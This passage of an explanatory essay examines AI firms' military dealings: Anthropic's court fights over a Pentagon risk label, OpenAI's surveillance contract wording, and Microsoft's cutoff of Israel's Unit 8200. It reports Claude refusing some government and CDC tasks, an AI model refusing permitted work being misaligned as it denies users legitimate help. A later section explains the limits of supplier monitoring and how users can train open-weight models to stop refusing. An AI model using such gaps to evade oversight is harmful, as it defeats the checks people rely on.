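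A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

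The courts read some of the same events differently. The appeals court majority in Washington mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a contractor, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei confirmed that he had no objection. The courts were also considering different laws. Lin's case involved a law on sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the appeals case covers "any person", which gives the government more room to act.

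On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. As of late November the court had not announced a decision, so the designation upheld in the earlier ruling still stood.

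### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of Anthropic's deadline, then negotiated additional wording after a public outcry. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both versions.

| | Original text, February 2026 | Added on 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | US persons | US persons and nationals |
| What it forbids | "Unconstrained monitoring" | Intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking or monitoring |
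| Which data it covers | "Private information" | Personal or identifiable information, including purchased data |
| Intelligence agencies | Must follow existing law | The NSA and similar Pentagon agencies need a new agreement, according to OpenAI |

The word "unconstrained" ruled out very little, because monitoring is constrained if a supervisor approves a search of ten million people's records for a stated purpose and sets a 90-day limit. Axios' *Scoop* also points out that the term "private information" would have left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers available.

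The amendment explicitly closes that gap, the issue over which Anthropic's talks had collapsed three days earlier. A Pentagon official told Axios this showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The department may instead have thought the new wording was weaker than what Anthropic had demanded.

That reading has some basis. The amendment covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but American agencies can lawfully target a foreigner, keep the messages of Americans in contact with that person, and search those messages later. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, suggested that "tracking" and "monitoring" might mean watching someone over time, in which case a single query about who had visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight might be allowed. The wording on purchased data also records only what the department "understands"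 the limit to mean, which is weaker than a direct ban.

In surveillance law, "US persons" covers citizens and permanent residents but not students on visas. The contract also cites the Fourth Amendment, which courts apply more broadly, so it is unclear whether the contract would protect a foreign doctoral student in Massachusetts, though it plainly would not protect Mara.

Another clause bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval. An army would comply if it used the system to rank targets and an officer signed the list, however quickly. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood in February, even if the department changes them. In the published text, however, only the sentence on testing gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without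 a date, so a court might have to decide which version applies.

OpenAI has published only extracts of its Pentagon contract, and unpublished clauses can weaken the published ones. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered "Yes, I am" when asked whether he was worried about a later dispute over what was legal.

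### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has gone further and cut off services to a military customer, Israel's Unit 8200. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes. The project began under Yossi Sariel, the commander whose book had described a "target machine".

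On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere in the world. That policy protects far more people than a clause about US persons, and it would cover Mara.

In May 2025, Microsoft published a review that found no evidence its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but the company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After an article by journalists alerted the company in August, staff checked Microsoft's business records, without reading the customer's files, and found support for parts of the story.

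The withdrawal seems to have had a modest effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off the European servers within days of the first article, and its sources said that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, continued. The unit lost some tools and had to move its data, but there is no public evidence that the withdrawal stopped the surveillance.

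### What a supplier can see and stop

An AI company can enforce its limits mainly by writing a usage policy, training the model to refuse certain requests, and monitoring accounts for misuse. The commercial version of Claude has all three, and its monitoring can intervene in real time. The version for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Once the model runs on a classified system, the company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Lin called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

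Anthropic won in California partly by showing that it had no way to interfere with a deployed model, but it lost in Washington partly because Claude sometimes refused requests. Effective safeguards therefore strengthen the government's argument for treating a supplier as a risk.

OpenAI kept more control, at least on paper. It says that its models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, that it operates its own software for detecting misuse, and that staff with security clearances are involved. But the contract also allows "all lawful purposes", and Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, asked which term would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked a lawful use. The answer is not in the published extracts of the contract.

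Cloud-only deployment is meant to keep the models out of weapons. Anthropic had considered and rejected this approach because a drone can connect to a distant data centre. It does even less to prevent profiling, since software that ranks names can run entirely in a data centre.

Refusal training depends on the model recognising a harmful request. In their 2023 study of Reddit comments, Staab and colleagues found that commercial models hardly ever refused to infer personal traits. Google's PaLM 2 refused most often, rejecting about a tenth of the prompts, and many of those refusals seemed to be reactions to upsetting subjects such as domestic violence. More recent models, including GPT-5, have also inferred personal traits for researchers. A model might well refuse if a user openly said that the answers would decide whom to detain. But a secret police officer can ask for a summary of someone's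 views in much the same words as a market researcher would.

Stricter refusals would also block legitimate work. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

Monitoring also has a base-rate problem. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million accounts belong to people who profile others in order to harm them. A monitor that caught 90 of these and wrongly flagged one innocent account in 10,000 would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. Staff would have to read thousands of customers' private work to find the 90. The company already knows which of its customers are armies, but those are the customers that classified networks are most likely to prevent it from monitoring.

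### Who should set the limits

Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, must decide how the armed forces fight. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) made the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a commander cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to phone for permission to make an exception. If so, the Pentagon was right to object, because an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

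The appeals court was similarly cautious in April and declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other contractors, and he offered to help it switch. A company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose does not veto that purpose if others will sell it. This defence of refusal would be much weaker if Anthropic were the only firm with a capable model, because its refusal would then decide whether anyone could use one for that purpose. Refusal is therefore easiest to defend when other firms will supply a capable model, but it then does the least to prevent the use.

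At first, the department's own lawyers usually decide what "lawful" means. The administration considers its strikes on alleged drug boats lawful, and agencies say they need no warrant to buy personal data. Until a court or Congress intervenes, an "any lawful use" clause lets an agency decide whether its own conduct is lawful.

The argument for deferring to elected leaders is also weaker when the people being profiled live abroad. Mara cannot vote in the United States, and Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in Israel.

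Company limits have no democratic backing either, and executives can change them at will. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, wrote in her newsletter that AI companies keep their military policies vague to give their leaders flexibility. OpenAI was banning all military use when she joined in 2021 but had softened the ban by 2024. In *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the policy analyst John Peluso argues that Congress should set the rules, and that the most effective rule would restrict which personal data companies can sell. Such a law would bind every supplier and remain in force when a company changed its chief executive, but Congress has not yet passed one.

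### Rival suppliers and open models

Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders in February that their concerns were "understandable", but that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised them. Altman phoned Michael the next day, and within another day they had the outline of a deal. Customers outside the military could switch too, as one of Anthropic's partners did when it replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep working on a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

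Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties for refusing could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would make it harder for outsiders to learn about such disputes. They learned of the reported demand for bulk data only because these negotiations collapsed in public.

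Suppliers would have more influence if they all set the same limits. According to Fortune (2026), more than 100 Google workers asked their company to restrict military use of its Gemini models in similar ways. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* (Bang and Gallagher) reports that Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Anthropic and three rivals to ask whether they forbid government customers from analysing commercial data such as location records. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon did, the clause on purchased data could become a common minimum, but it would have the same loopholes and still protect only Americans.

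Suppliers cannot enforce even a common limit on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish them for anyone to download and run, so they have no accounts to close or logs to inspect, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. Tests by Yan and colleagues showed that such models can already infer traits from text.

An agency without a language model could not read millions of posts cheaply, but it could still profile people with simple rules, as the police in Xinjiang did, or with phone metadata, as the NSA did.
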